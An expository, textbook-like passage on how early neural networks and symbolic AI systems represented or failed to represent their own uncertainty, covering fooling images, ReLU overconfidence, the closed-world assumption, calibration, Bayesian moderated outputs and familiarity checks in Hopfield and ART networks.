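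Inverting the unit that separates 7s from 1s shows how such a search can move away from the data. Starting from x = 1 with a target of 1, the error signal is about 0.013. Multiplying it by the weight of 2 gives about 0.025, so x should rise. It keeps rising because the error shrinks as x grows but never reaches 0. A search for the best possible 7 therefore moves towards an absurdly long bar rather than a typical 7.

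Linden (1992), in the Usenet message *Re: Network Inversion*, traced network inversion to a 1986 paper by Williams, who trained a network on the data of NETtalk, a system for pronouncing English text, and then inverted it. Linden and Kindermann arrived at the method independently, experimented with handwritten digits, and published *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* in 1989. By Linden's account, they could easily generate counterexamples, inputs whose classification a person would correct, very near the boundaries between classes. A person could label these and add them to the training set, which would move the boundaries.

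A small change to an input so close to a boundary would change the network's answer. Such inputs are good evidence that the network's boundaries were in the wrong places, but weaker evidence about its confidence far from the data. Linden makes another observation that bears more directly on the missing record. An experimenter usually cannot calculate the input from the output, because many inputs lead to the same output. A vast number of images that are not 3s may produce the same ten output activities as a typical 3, so a later process that receives only those activities cannot distinguish those images from the 3.

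Linden also mentions experiments from 1992, by Thrun and Möller and by himself and Weber, that used the method to search for inputs that scored low on a "competence model". The experiments used these inputs to guide an autonomous agent into regions it had presumably not learned. This gave the agent an estimate of where its knowledge ended, but the estimate came from a model built for that purpose.

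### Meaningless images with confident answers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran a much larger search a quarter of a century after Linden and Kindermann's paper. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), they tested two networks. One was a version of LeNet, a digit reader from the 1990s. It differed slightly from the original in the function its units applied to their sums, and it misread 0.94% of its test digits. The other, AlexNet, had learned from 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes.

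The main method was simulated evolution. A program began with random images, altered one at random, and showed the result to the network. If the altered image scored higher for some class than any earlier image had, the program kept it as the new best image for that class. In one version, each pixel could change separately, which tends to produce images like television static. In another, a small formula generated the whole image, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

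Within 50 generations, every run on the digit reader produced unrecognisable images for each of the ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on AlexNet, whose median confidence across classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images above 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also used inversion, passing gradients back to the pixels, to produce mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence.

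The patterned images had features of the classes the network assigned them to. Those it classified as 1s tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as 2s tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence a little. An image needed only features that separated its class from the other 999, not the overall structure of the object, because training had only required the network to tell the classes apart.

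This supports the explanation Nguyen and colleagues favour, that a network which learns only answer probabilities divides all possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to a class may be vastly larger than the part its training examples occupy, and the network can give high confidence to an image far from the region's boundaries even if the image resembles no example. They suggest that a model which also learned how common each kind of image is could discount its answer for improbable images. They could not test this, because such models did not then work well on large photographs.

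Their attempts to fix the fault by retraining gave mixed results. They gave the digit reader an eleventh class for fooling images, this time with 6,000 examples, and retrained it. Evolution then produced new images that the retrained network called digits with 99.99% confidence. Repeating the cycle 15 times did not help, even though fooling images eventually made up a quarter of the training set. With AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of drawing formula to the fooling class. It had learned to detect the formula's style rather than unfamiliar images in general.

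All these images came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how a network responds to the unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested both. Their digit-reading network had a test error of 0.51%. They recorded its average confidence in its top answer for several kinds of image and set a confidence threshold that would accept 95% of real digits.

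| Images shown to the digit reader | Average confidence | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| Items of clothing | 65.4% | 12.1% |
| Photographs in shades of grey | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| Smoothed random noise | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

The network gave a digit for every one of these images, but it was generally less confident than it was with real digits. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold would have stopped nearly all the noise and photographs. It would have stopped fewer of the letters, though some of that confidence is reasonable, since an O looks much like a 0. A threshold worked much less well for a network that sorted colour photographs into ten classes. The threshold that accepted 95% of the kind of photographs it was trained to sort also accepted 78.3%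 of pictures of house numbers. Rejecting by confidence can therefore work on some novel inputs and fail on others, and the adjusted noise shows that an input can defeat it completely.

### A theorem about distant inputs

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence far from the data is unavoidable in ReLU networks. A hidden unit in these networks outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has no maximum, unlike that of a logistic unit. The network produces a score f for each class and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax formula, which divides each class's e^f by the total of e^f over all classes.

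As long as the same hidden units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula per class in each. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and return to it, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. There, each score rises or falls at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit.

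Suppose three classes have the following scores in the last region:

A: 0.5α  B: 0.3α + 2  C: 0.1α

At α = 1, B leads with a confidence of 78%. At α = 10, A and B are level with just under 50% each. At α = 50, the scores are 25, 17 and 5, and A's confidence is 99.97%. A's score grows fastest, so its confidence approaches 100% as α increases further.

The theorem requires that, within each region, no two classes have exactly the same rates of change for every pixel. Such a match would be very unusual in a trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie for the highest rate. The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit. Images don't meet this condition because pixel values have a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images.

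To test this, they multiplied random noise by larger and larger numbers until the network was 99.9% confident. The ordinary digit reader needed a median factor of only 1.5. When they then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. A reader they had trained to be unsure about noise needed a median factor of 3 × 10^15, and none of its images stayed above 95% in the permitted range. Training can therefore greatly reduce the problem for valid images, although it cannot remove it when pixel values are unlimited.

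Most early networks had logistic hidden units, so the theorem does not cover them, and their outputs settle on plateaus as described above. The theorem does apply to the single unit that separates 7s from 1s, which has no hidden layer to saturate. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that when hidden units respond to an input's closeness to stored points, confidence becomes nearly equal for all classes far from those points. Meinke and Hein, in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, later found a way to guarantee low confidence far from the data with ReLU networks as well. High confidence on distant inputs therefore comes from particular designs and is not an inevitable result of learning from examples.

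### When a search finds nothing

Unlike the digit reader, symbolic programs of the same years could detect that they had failed to find an answer. Suppose a program stores each capital city as a separate statement and answers a question by trying to prove the answer from those statements. If it has Finland's capital but not Australia's, a question about Australia makes it search all its statements and stop without a proof. The search is sure to stop because the table of facts is finite, though in richer logics it may never stop. The program can then report the missing proof as "I don't know", much as people quickly say "don't know" when a first check of memory turns up nothing relevant.

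Some researchers went further and gave programs explicit statements about their own knowledge. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) described TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts add rules to systems like MYCIN, which diagnosed infections. An expanded version of the paper described its purpose as enabling a program to "know what it knows".

In one example, an expert types a rule that recommends high-technology shares to clients who are in a 50% tax bracket and follow the market closely. TEIRESIAS checks the rule against a summary of existing rules on the subject, which it built by counting what they usually mention. It reports that most rules mentioning those two conditions also mention the client's investment experience, and offers to add a clause. In another example, the expert mentions Georgia Pacific, and TEIRESIAS reports that it cannot interpret the sentence because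 those words are unknown. Once the expert explains that Georgia Pacific is the name of a stock, the program consults a description of what it must record about any stock and prompts the expert for the missing items.

TEIRESIAS also used rules about rules. One of them, for pelvic abscesses, was to try the rules that mention one family of bacteria before those that mention another. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the summaries and the reports of unknown words provide monitoring, and the rules about rules provide control. A trained network had no counterpart to either, because it had no separate statements to count, compare or put in order.

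TEIRESIAS monitored the content of its store, not whether that content was true. A false rule that mentioned all the usual conditions would match the summary perfectly. Davis and Buchanan similarly stress that their rules about rules assess how useful another rule is likely to be, not whether it is valid. The program could report what it contained and some of what it lacked, but it could not use this information to identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

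Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, offered a logic for such reasoning. His autoepistemic logic models how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. A standard example is a man who concludes that he has no older brother. He has no direct evidence for this. He believes that if he had an older brother he would know it, and he notices that he knows of none. If B stands for "I have an older brother" and L for "I believe that", the steps are:

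1. B → LB (if I had an older brother, I would believe it)
2. B does not follow from anything I believe, so ¬LB (I do not believe it)
3. Therefore ¬B (I have no older brother)

The man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon reasoned in the same way. The logic can also express ignorance. If the agent has no reason to think it would know whether a claim is true, it stops after the second step. It then believes neither the claim nor its opposite, and can say so. The agent also withdraws its conclusion about the brother if a birth certificate turns up. Logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion are called nonmonotonic.

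Moore's agent is an idealisation that must survey everything that follows from its beliefs to establish what does not. Its premises may also fail to settle what it believes. Suppose it accepts "if I don't believe it is raining, the match is on" and "if I don't believe the match is on, it is raining". It can believe that the match is on and not that it is raining, or the reverse, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński later argued that a rival system, Reiter's default logic, captures Moore's own intuitions better than his logic does. The disagreement is about how to formalise the idea, and neither side had to recover the agent's beliefs from a network's weights.

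### "Not found" becomes "false"

In practice, many symbolic programs drew the older-brother inference about everything. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this principle the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats any positive fact it cannot prove as false. In his example, if an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the program concludes that the flight does not connect them.

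The assumption reduces how much a database has to store. An airline with 1,000 flights and 200 cities would have 1,000 true connections to store, against almost 40 million false ones. Reiter shows the effect of leaving out false facts with an example of four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the database does not state that anyone does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, which is what most users would want.

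That answer is right only if the list is complete. Reiter says the assumption presumes total knowledge of the subject. If nobody knew whether a teaches C, he says, it would be wrong to leave the fact out and let the program infer that it is false. He thought the assumption was justified in most applications. The program cannot check whether the list is complete, because an omitted fact and a false one are both absent from the table.

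Partial knowledge causes a more serious problem. Suppose a database states that the parcel is in Boston or Vancouver. The program cannot prove that it is in Boston, so it concludes that the parcel is not there. It concludes the same about Vancouver, and together these conclusions contradict the database. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive claim each. "The parcel is in Boston or Vancouver" makes two positive claims, so it is not a Horn clause. Reiter's guarantee therefore covers only databases that cannot express this kind of uncertainty.

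The programming language Prolog, widely used in artificial intelligence, similarly treated negation as failure to find a proof. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that a set of definite clauses, each with exactly one positive claim, can never imply that a simple fact is false. Such a program can only answer "yes" or find nothing, and the closed-world assumption turns finding nothing into "no". With or without that assumption, the program cannot give all three of the answers "yes", "no" and "I don't know".

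If a customer asks a closed-world airline program about a flight added this morning that the clerk hasn't entered yet, the program answers with a confident "no". This answer is as misleading as a digit reader's confident "7" for a ruled line, but it is much easier to fix. A programmer can switch off the closed-world assumption without changing any stored facts, and the same failed search will then produce "I don't know". The digit reader can't be fixed this way because its 8,020 numbers contain no failed search to reinterpret.

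## Did a network's output scores tell it how much it knew?

The digit reader picks the digit with the highest output score, but an engineer who can see the scores has reason to trust a "3" that wins with 0.98 more than one that wins with 0.55. Under the usual training methods, these scores approach the probability of each class given the input. This result is the best argument that early networks' scores carried some graded information about how reliable their answers were.

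### Why outputs approach probabilities

Suppose 100 training images show the same ambiguous stroke, which 60 of the writers meant as a 1 and 40 meant as a 7. The output unit for "1" has a target of 1 on 60 of these images and 0 on the other 40. Because the images are identical, the unit has to give all of them the same output, y. If a share p of the images are 1s, the average squared error is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

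The last term does not depend on y, so the error is lowest when y = p, which here is 0.6. The most popular alternative to squared error was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily:

−p log y − (1 − p) log(1 − y)

Its slope with respect to y is (y − p) / (y(1 − y)), which is zero only at y = p. Both measures therefore lead to the same output.

Every target is 0 or 1, so the network gets its probability from examples that pull the output in opposite directions. With cross-entropy, the error signal for an output unit is the target minus the output. When the output is 0.6, the sixty 1s pull it up by 60 × 0.4 = 24 and the forty 7s pull it down by 40 × 0.6 = 24, so it stays at 0.6.

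*Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gave short proofs of the result in its title for any number of classes. A textbook had established the two-class case for squared error in 1973, and several papers had derived the general result around 1990, but Richard and Lippmann found that many people who used networks did not understand it. Users often took an output well away from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training, though such an output may be correct if the classes overlap.

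The proofs assume unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to produce the right probabilities. To see how close a real network could come, Richard and Lippmann invented problems with a single number as input, so that they could calculate the true probabilities. A network with 24 hidden units, trained on 4,000 examples of each class, followed the true curves closely. The estimates were worse with only 4 hidden units or 1,000 examples per class.

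Probabilities for ten digits should also add up to 1, but the outputs of separate logistic units don't have to. The softmax formula, which Bridle described in 1990, ensures that they do. Richard and Lippmann thought softmax might be unnecessary because the outputs of their logistic networks added up to nearly 1 without it.

Engineers can apply Chow's rule directly to outputs of this kind by rejecting an input when no output reaches the threshold. They can also correct for a change in how common the classes are. Suppose half the patients in the training set had a certain disease, but only 1% of patients at a clinic have it, and the network outputs 0.9 for "ill" and 0.1 for "well" for a new patient there. The engineer divides each output by the class's share of the training set and multiplies by its share at the clinic. This gives 0.9 / 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.018 for "ill" and 0.1 / 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.198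 for "well", so the probability of illness is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%. The correction requires no retraining, but someone has to supply the clinic's rate, because the network's output doesn't reflect it.

### Rejecting doubtful postcodes

A network that read American postcodes shows how well such outputs worked in practice. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes training it on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office and 2,549 printed digits. Each hidden unit responded to a small patch of the image, and units that looked for the same feature in different places shared their weights, so the network's 98,442 connections had only 2,578 independent values. The target was 1 for the correct digit's output unit and −1 for the others, so a unit that gives its digit a probability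 p of being correct should output 2p − 1.

The network misread 3.4% of a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits. Le Cun and colleagues remarked that a user cares less about this raw error rate than about how many images the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. Their machine accepted an answer only if it met three conditions:

- the highest output was above one threshold
- the second-highest output was below another
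- the gap between them was above a third

The machine had to reject 5.7% of the whole test set to bring the error rate down to 1%. On the handwritten digits alone, where all the errors occurred, it had to reject 9%.

The network's outputs distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. The network misread about 92 of the 2,707 images (3.4%). Rejecting about 154 images (5.7%) left roughly 26 errors, so about 66 of the rejected images were ones it had misread. Rejecting 154 images at random would have removed about five errors.

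The true performance may have been somewhat worse, because Le Cun and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test images. But the figures may also understate the quality of the confidence signal. About half the errors came from an earlier program that had separated the digits badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the test set. If the network confidently and correctly reads a 4 that was mislabelled as a 9, the result counts as an error, even though a good confidence signal should not reject it.

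In the quiz comparison, this network is much more like contestant B, whose signal separates strong questions from weak ones, than contestant A, who has no such signal. But all of its test images were supposed to be digits. Le Cun and colleagues also showed some strangely drawn digits that the network classified correctly even though they looked quite unlike anything in the training set. A machine that refused every unusual image would have rejected these, so the test gave no reason to refuse inputs just because they were unfamiliar.

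### A halfway digit and an unknown letter

The proof that outputs approach probabilities depends on the training data. The total error is the sum of the errors on all inputs, each weighted by how often that input occurs. An input that never occurs has a weight of zero, so the network can give it any output from 0 to 1 without changing the total error. Richard and Lippmann saw this in their simulations, where the estimates were worst for inputs that were improbable under every class.

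Perfect estimates would leave a different problem. Compare a digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9 with a letter that the network has never seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image x is

P(class | x) = P(x | class) × P(class) / P(x)

Suppose 4s and 9s are equally common, and writers produce the halfway shape once in a thousand times whether they mean a 4 or a 9. The correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Now suppose the letter's shape turns up once in a trillion times among 4s, equally often among 9s, and even less often among the other digits. The correct probabilities are again close to 0.5 and 0.5, because dividing by P(x), the frequency of the image among all images, cancels the difference between a thousand and a trillion. If the letter's shape were nine times as common among 4s as among 9s, the formula would give "4" a high probability, 0.9.

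An engineer cannot tell from a score of 0.5 whether an image is ambiguous or of a kind the network has not learned, and the two problems call for different responses. The halfway digit is ambiguous. More examples of it would confirm that writers mean a 4 half the time, so a postal clerk would do better to check the name of the town. The letter is unfamiliar to the network, and a few labelled examples and an output unit for letters could remove the doubt. Checking the town's name to decide between 4 and 9 would be pointless for a letter.

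With ten separate logistic outputs, an engineer can check more than one score. The halfway digit should produce two activities near 0.5, while the letter might leave all ten near 0. Le Cun and colleagues' conditions would catch both patterns. Softmax discards information about the overall size of the sums entering the units, because only the differences between them affect its outputs. Suppose the sum for "4" is −3 and the other nine sums are −6. Logistic units output 0.05 for "4" and less than 0.003 for every other digit, which suggests that the image is not a digit. From the same sums, softmax gives "4" a probability of 69%.

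However, the outputs of a logistic network are not reliably all low for unfamiliar inputs. In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, they added up to almost 1 even for inputs far outside the range of the training data. Only the networks whose hidden units respond to inputs near a stored centre had outputs that fell towards 0 there. Richard and Lippmann considered this drop a weakness in estimating probabilities, although detecting unfamiliar inputs requires it.

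### Uncertainty about the weights

In 1991, Denker and leCun, who had helped build the postcode reader, proposed a more principled remedy in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They started from the fact that training returns one set of weights, although many other sets fit the examples almost as well. If all of these sets give similar outputs for an image, the training data are sufficient to determine the answer. If the outputs are very different, the answer depends on which set training happened to find. This uncertainty reflects ignorance rather than ambiguity. Denker and leCun pointed out that it can remain even when the training data contain no mistakes or ambiguities, because it comes from a shortage of data.

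They estimated how far each weight could move by looking at the curvature of the training error. If a small change to a weight makes the error rise steeply, the data have fixed that weight firmly. If the error barely changes, the weight could have had many other values. The variance of an output is then approximately the sum, over all the weights, of

(sensitivity of the output to the weight)² / (β × curvature for the weight)

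The sensitivity is how much the output for this image would change if the weight changed slightly, and a variant of back-propagation calculates it. The constant β expresses overall confidence in the training data. The network then outputs an error bar with its best guess.

Denker and leCun combined this with a way of turning outputs into probabilities. They ran the trained network on a separate set of labelled images and plotted the outputs as points. The 0s and 1s formed two clusters with few stragglers between them, but 3s and 5s were much harder to separate. The probability that a new image is a 3 depends on how many of the points near its outputs are 3s, with each point blurred according to its error bar. After what they called "ruthless approximations", this procedure reduced to a version of softmax that treats tightly clustered digits differently from widely scattered ones. In the paper,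 they did not measure whether the error bars improved rejection, and they conceded that β is hard to measure.

In 1992, MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be an average over all plausible weights, with each set counted according to how probable the data make it. He offered a simple approximation and called the result a moderated output. Let a be the sum that enters an output unit under the best weights, and let s² be the variance of that sum due to uncertainty about the weights. The moderated output is

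1 / (1 + e^(−κa)), where κ = 1 / √(1 + πs²/8)

If the weights are certain, s² is 0, κ is 1 and the output doesn't change, so a sum of 4 gives 0.98. If s² is 16, κ is 0.37, which reduces the sum to 1.48 and the output to 0.815. The exact average is about 0.82, so the approximation is good here. The average falls because the logistic function flattens near 1. Weights that raise the sum from 4 to 8 add less than 0.02 to the output, while weights that lower it from 4 to 0 subtract 0.48.

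Moderation can change which answers an engineer rejects. Suppose another image has a sum of 3 and no uncertainty about the weights, which gives a score of 0.95. The image with a sum of 4 scores higher than this one before moderation but lower after it, and a threshold of 0.9 would then reject it. MacKay reported that moderation improved performance.

Moderation cannot replace a test for unfamiliar inputs. For example, the unit that separates 7s from 1s by their top bar, with a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, gave the ruled line at x = 5 odds of 22,000 to 1 of being a 7. If the training set contained only 50 figures, half of them with a normal bar, the curvature would be about 50 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 5.3 for both the weight and the bias, so each would have a variance of about 0.19 if β is 1. At x = 5 the sum is five times the weight plus the bias, so s² is (25 + 1) × 0.19, or about 4.9. Moderation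 shrinks the sum from 10 to 5.8 and the odds to about 340 to 1, which is a large improvement but still strongly favors a 7.

With 5,000 figures in the same proportions, s² is only 0.05 and the odds stay at about 20,000 to 1. The data now determine the weight precisely, although none of the 5,000 figures resembled a ruled line. The calculation assumes that the odds grow at a steady rate as the bar gets longer, and treats only the rate as uncertain. Figures with x = −1 and x = 1 determine that rate without testing the assumption. Adding a thousand 7s with x = 5 to the training set would change the curvature by only about 0.2%, so s² is almost the same whether or not training included such figures. Moderation may have a larger effect in a network with hidden units, because the data leave more of its weights uncertain, but it still measures uncertainty within a chosen formula.

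The full calculation also took a lot of computation for large networks, because it has to account for weights that can compensate for one another. Suppose two hidden units were always on together during training. The data then fix the total of their outgoing weights but not how it divides between them, so an input that turns on only one of the units should get a very wide error bar. Denker and leCun's formula doesn't capture this because it uses the curvature for each weight separately, and by that measure both weights look firmly fixed. Capturing such effects requires the curvature for every pair of weights. For the small digit reader with 8,020 adjustable numbers, that means computing a table of about 32 million pairs and then inverting it. Denker and leCun's shortcut needs only 8,020 curvatures, and its running time grows in proportion to the time the network takes to compute an output.

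Both methods also approximate the range of plausible weights with a bell-shaped distribution around the one solution that training found. This approximation can be poor if there is little data, or if quite different sets of weights fit the data equally well.

A moderated output is also a single number, so it can't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Every plausible set of weights might give the halfway digit a 0.5 probability of being a "4", while for the unknown letter half of the sets might give 0.98 and half 0.02. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so an engineer needs to keep the spread as well to tell them apart.

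Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004), in *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*, used the spread in their work on predicting deaths among trauma patients. They objected to rejection rules based on a single probability, because that probability is an estimate and is more precise for some patients than for others. Their method samples thousands of plausible versions of a classifier and marks a case as "unsure" if too many of them disagree with the overall answer. They used classifiers based on stored neighbouring cases instead of neural networks. The method would mark the unknown letter as "unsure". But if every version gave a patient a 60% chance of survival, all of them would predict survival and the case would count as sure, despite a 40% chance of error. Disagreement between versions is evidence of ignorance, so a designer who also wants to catch ambiguity must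 check the probability.

### Calibration in small and large networks

On familiar inputs, plain outputs were often good enough. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, such as whether a letter comes from the first half of the alphabet. They trained each model on 4,000 cases, sorted its predictions on a separate test set into ten groups, from 0 to 0.1 up to 0.9 to 1, and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of cases where the answer was "yes".

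For the neural networks, the two figures matched closely. Correcting the predictions afterwards seemed to help a little on only one of the eight problems, which involved types of forest cover, and might have done slight harm on the others. Among the other methods, boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no questions, systematically pushed their predictions towards the middle, while naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1. The results overstate how well calibrated all the methods were, however, because for each problem Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted the best-calibrated version of each method they had found.

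Twelve years later, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues then varied the networks one feature at a time. Calibration became worse when they added layers, made layers wider, used batch normalisation (a technique that steadies the activities of hidden units during training) or reduced weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). They did not claim to have proved what causes overconfidence. Even the smallest networks in their experiments on size were somewhat miscalibrated, so their contrast between old and new networks describes only a tendency.

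They did suggest a mechanism, which follows from the same calculation that makes outputs approach probabilities. In the example of the stroke, 100 identical images had conflicting labels. In a real training set of photographs, nearly every image occurs once and has one label, so the observed frequency of its class is 1. A small network cannot treat each image separately, so its output is something like an average over similar images. A large network can classify almost every training image correctly. It can then reduce the error further only by raising its confidence towards 100%. With cross-entropy, going from 95% to 99.9% on a correctly labelled training image cuts the error from 0.051 to 0.001. On new images, where the network still makes mistakes, the extra confidence is unwarranted.

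In one of their training runs, for example, the network's cross-entropy on test images rose late in the run, which means that its probabilities were getting worse, while its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who watched only the error rate would have missed the problem.

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, was often also the most effective. It divides all the sums that enter softmax by one constant, which the engineer chooses using labelled images kept out of training. If three classes have sums of 6, 2 and 0, the top class gets 98%. Dividing the sums by 2 gives 3, 1 and 0, and the top class gets 84%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers don't change.

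MacKay's κ also shrinks the sums, but by a different amount for each input. For a given input, a κ of 0.37 has the same effect as a temperature of 2.7. Temperature scaling applies the same constant to ambiguous digits, clear digits and unknown letters. With two classes, it cannot change which inputs get higher confidence than others, so it leaves discrimination unchanged. Guo and colleagues also assume that the images used to choose the constant come from the same source as those the network will later classify. The procedure does not adjust the constant if the network is given letters instead of digits.

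### What a calibrated output is about

Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the network. The digit reader that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence close to its accuracy on digits, but the same network was still fairly confident on letters, where every answer it could give was wrong. Good calibration on past inputs is therefore strong evidence that a network will be well calibrated on future inputs of the same kind, but weak evidence for other kinds.

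When the output for the ambiguous stroke settles at 0.6, it represents the proportion of people who mean a 1 when they draw that stroke. Because the network answers "1", 0.6 is also its chance of being right. The postcode reader's success at rejection shows how useful it is for one number to measure both. But a network that has learned too little can be uncertain even when the task is not ambiguous. A student who has no idea how a word is spelled does not believe that the spelling varies from one dictionary to another, but a single output of 0.5 could mean either that the network has not learned the answer or that the answer itself varies.

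No part of these networks used the score. The calculation ends at the output layer, so an output of 0.55 has no different kind of effect within the network from an output of 0.98. Low outputs did not make the network search longer or request another image. Le Cun and colleagues chose the thresholds, and a few lines of ordinary code compared the outputs with them. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the outputs supplied information for monitoring, while the engineers provided the meta-level that interpreted it and the control that acted on it.

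Denker and leCun's error bars come closer to showing how much the network knew. If a trainer adds another thousand examples of the ambiguous stroke, the probability stays near 0.6 because writers still disagree about it, but the error bar shrinks. To calculate the error bar, an engineer needs the curvature for each weight as well as the weight itself. Ordinary training discarded the curvatures, so for the small digit reader the engineer would have to store a second list of 8,020 numbers measuring how firmly the training data fixed each weight.

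## How were networks made to refuse unfamiliar inputs?

Smieja and Mühlenbein used the "dog-paw test" in 1992 to illustrate a weakness of networks that otherwise read digits very well. In this hypothetical test, a dog puts its paw on a digit reader's unattended writing tablet. Vasconcelos remarks in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (1995) that the output of many of these networks would be unpredictable. To refuse the paw print, a system has to compare it with something kept from training, and ordinary training keeps only the weights. Researchers of the period found several other things to keep, and which inputs a system accepted depended on what they chose.

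### A memory that can settle on nothing

One of the first networks of the revival already had a way to signal that an input was unfamiliar. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recalls a whole stored pattern from part of it. Every unit connects to every other, with no layers, and each is either on or off. The weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they are in the same state, minus the number in which they differ. The units start in some pattern and update one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up its weights from the units that are on, then turns on if the sum is above its threshold and off if it is below. The network normally settles into a stable state, ideally the stored pattern most like the starting one.

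Hopfield usually set the thresholds to 0, which made the network what he called a "forced categorizer". Suppose the network has 100 units and one stored pattern, in which 50 units are on. The starting pattern has 30 of those 50 on and 20 of the other 50. Each of the 50 units that are on in the stored pattern then gets a sum of about 30 − 20 = 10 and turns on, and each of the other 50 gets about −10 and turns off. The network recalls the stored pattern perfectly, even though the starting pattern was little better than random.

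The state in which every unit is off is also stable, but with thresholds of 0 the network very rarely reaches it. Raising all the thresholds makes this outcome likely. In the example, if the thresholds are 20, sums of 10 and −10 are both too low, so the units almost certainly switch off one after another until none is on. A start with 45 units from the first group and 5 from the second gives a sum of about 40, which is above the threshold, so the network still recalls the pattern. Hopfield described the all-off state as "positive recognition that the starting state is not familiar". The same process recalls memories and refuses unfamiliar inputs, so the network needs no separate filter.

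The right threshold depends on the stored patterns. In the example, the stored pattern supports each of its own units with a sum of 49, so a threshold of 50 would make the network refuse even a perfect copy. Some stable states also correspond to no memory. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (the storage rule makes both stable), and 10% ended in states with no obvious meaning. Hopfield gave no comparable figures for raised thresholds, so it is unclear how well the all-off state separated familiar starts from unfamiliar ones.

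His other test of familiarity used an overloaded memory. A network of this kind can hold about 15 patterns per 100 units before recall becomes poor, and Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units. None of them was stable, so the network could not recall any. Yet he could usually tell stored patterns from new ones by counting how many units changed state in the first moments, because unfamiliar patterns caused faster change. The network still held information about which patterns it had seen, though it could no longer reproduce them, much as a person may recognise an answer they cannot recall. The memory itself did not use this signal, and Hopfield added that only further units or devices that averaged over the whole group could read it.

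### The vigilance test

Carpenter and Grossberg made a familiarity check part of a network's ordinary operation in their adaptive resonance theory, whose first full version for on-off inputs appeared in 1987. They wanted a network that could keep learning without overwriting what it had learned before. It sorts inputs into categories that it forms for itself and keeps a template for each one, a list of the features that the category's members share. An input goes through these steps:

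1. The network selects the category whose template fits the input best.
2. It compares the template with the input and applies the vigilance test, |I ∩ w| / |I| ≥ ρ. Here |I| is the number of features in the input, |I ∩ w| is the number that also appear in the template, and ρ is the vigilance, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. If the input passes, the template loses any features that the input lacks.
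4. If the input fails, a reset signal switches that category off for the moment, and the network tries the next best.
5. If every existing category fails, an unused one takes the input as its template.

Suppose an image has 40 inked pixels, and 34 of them are in the template for one style of 8. The match is 0.85, so the image passes at a vigilance of 0.8 and fails at 0.9.

In the postcode reader, ordinary code outside the network compared the outputs with thresholds. Here the comparison happens inside the network and determines what the network does next, so the design has both monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. But the network responds to an unfamiliar input by learning it. The paw print would become the first member of a new category, and an engineer who wanted a refusal would have to treat the creation of a category as a signal to refuse the input.

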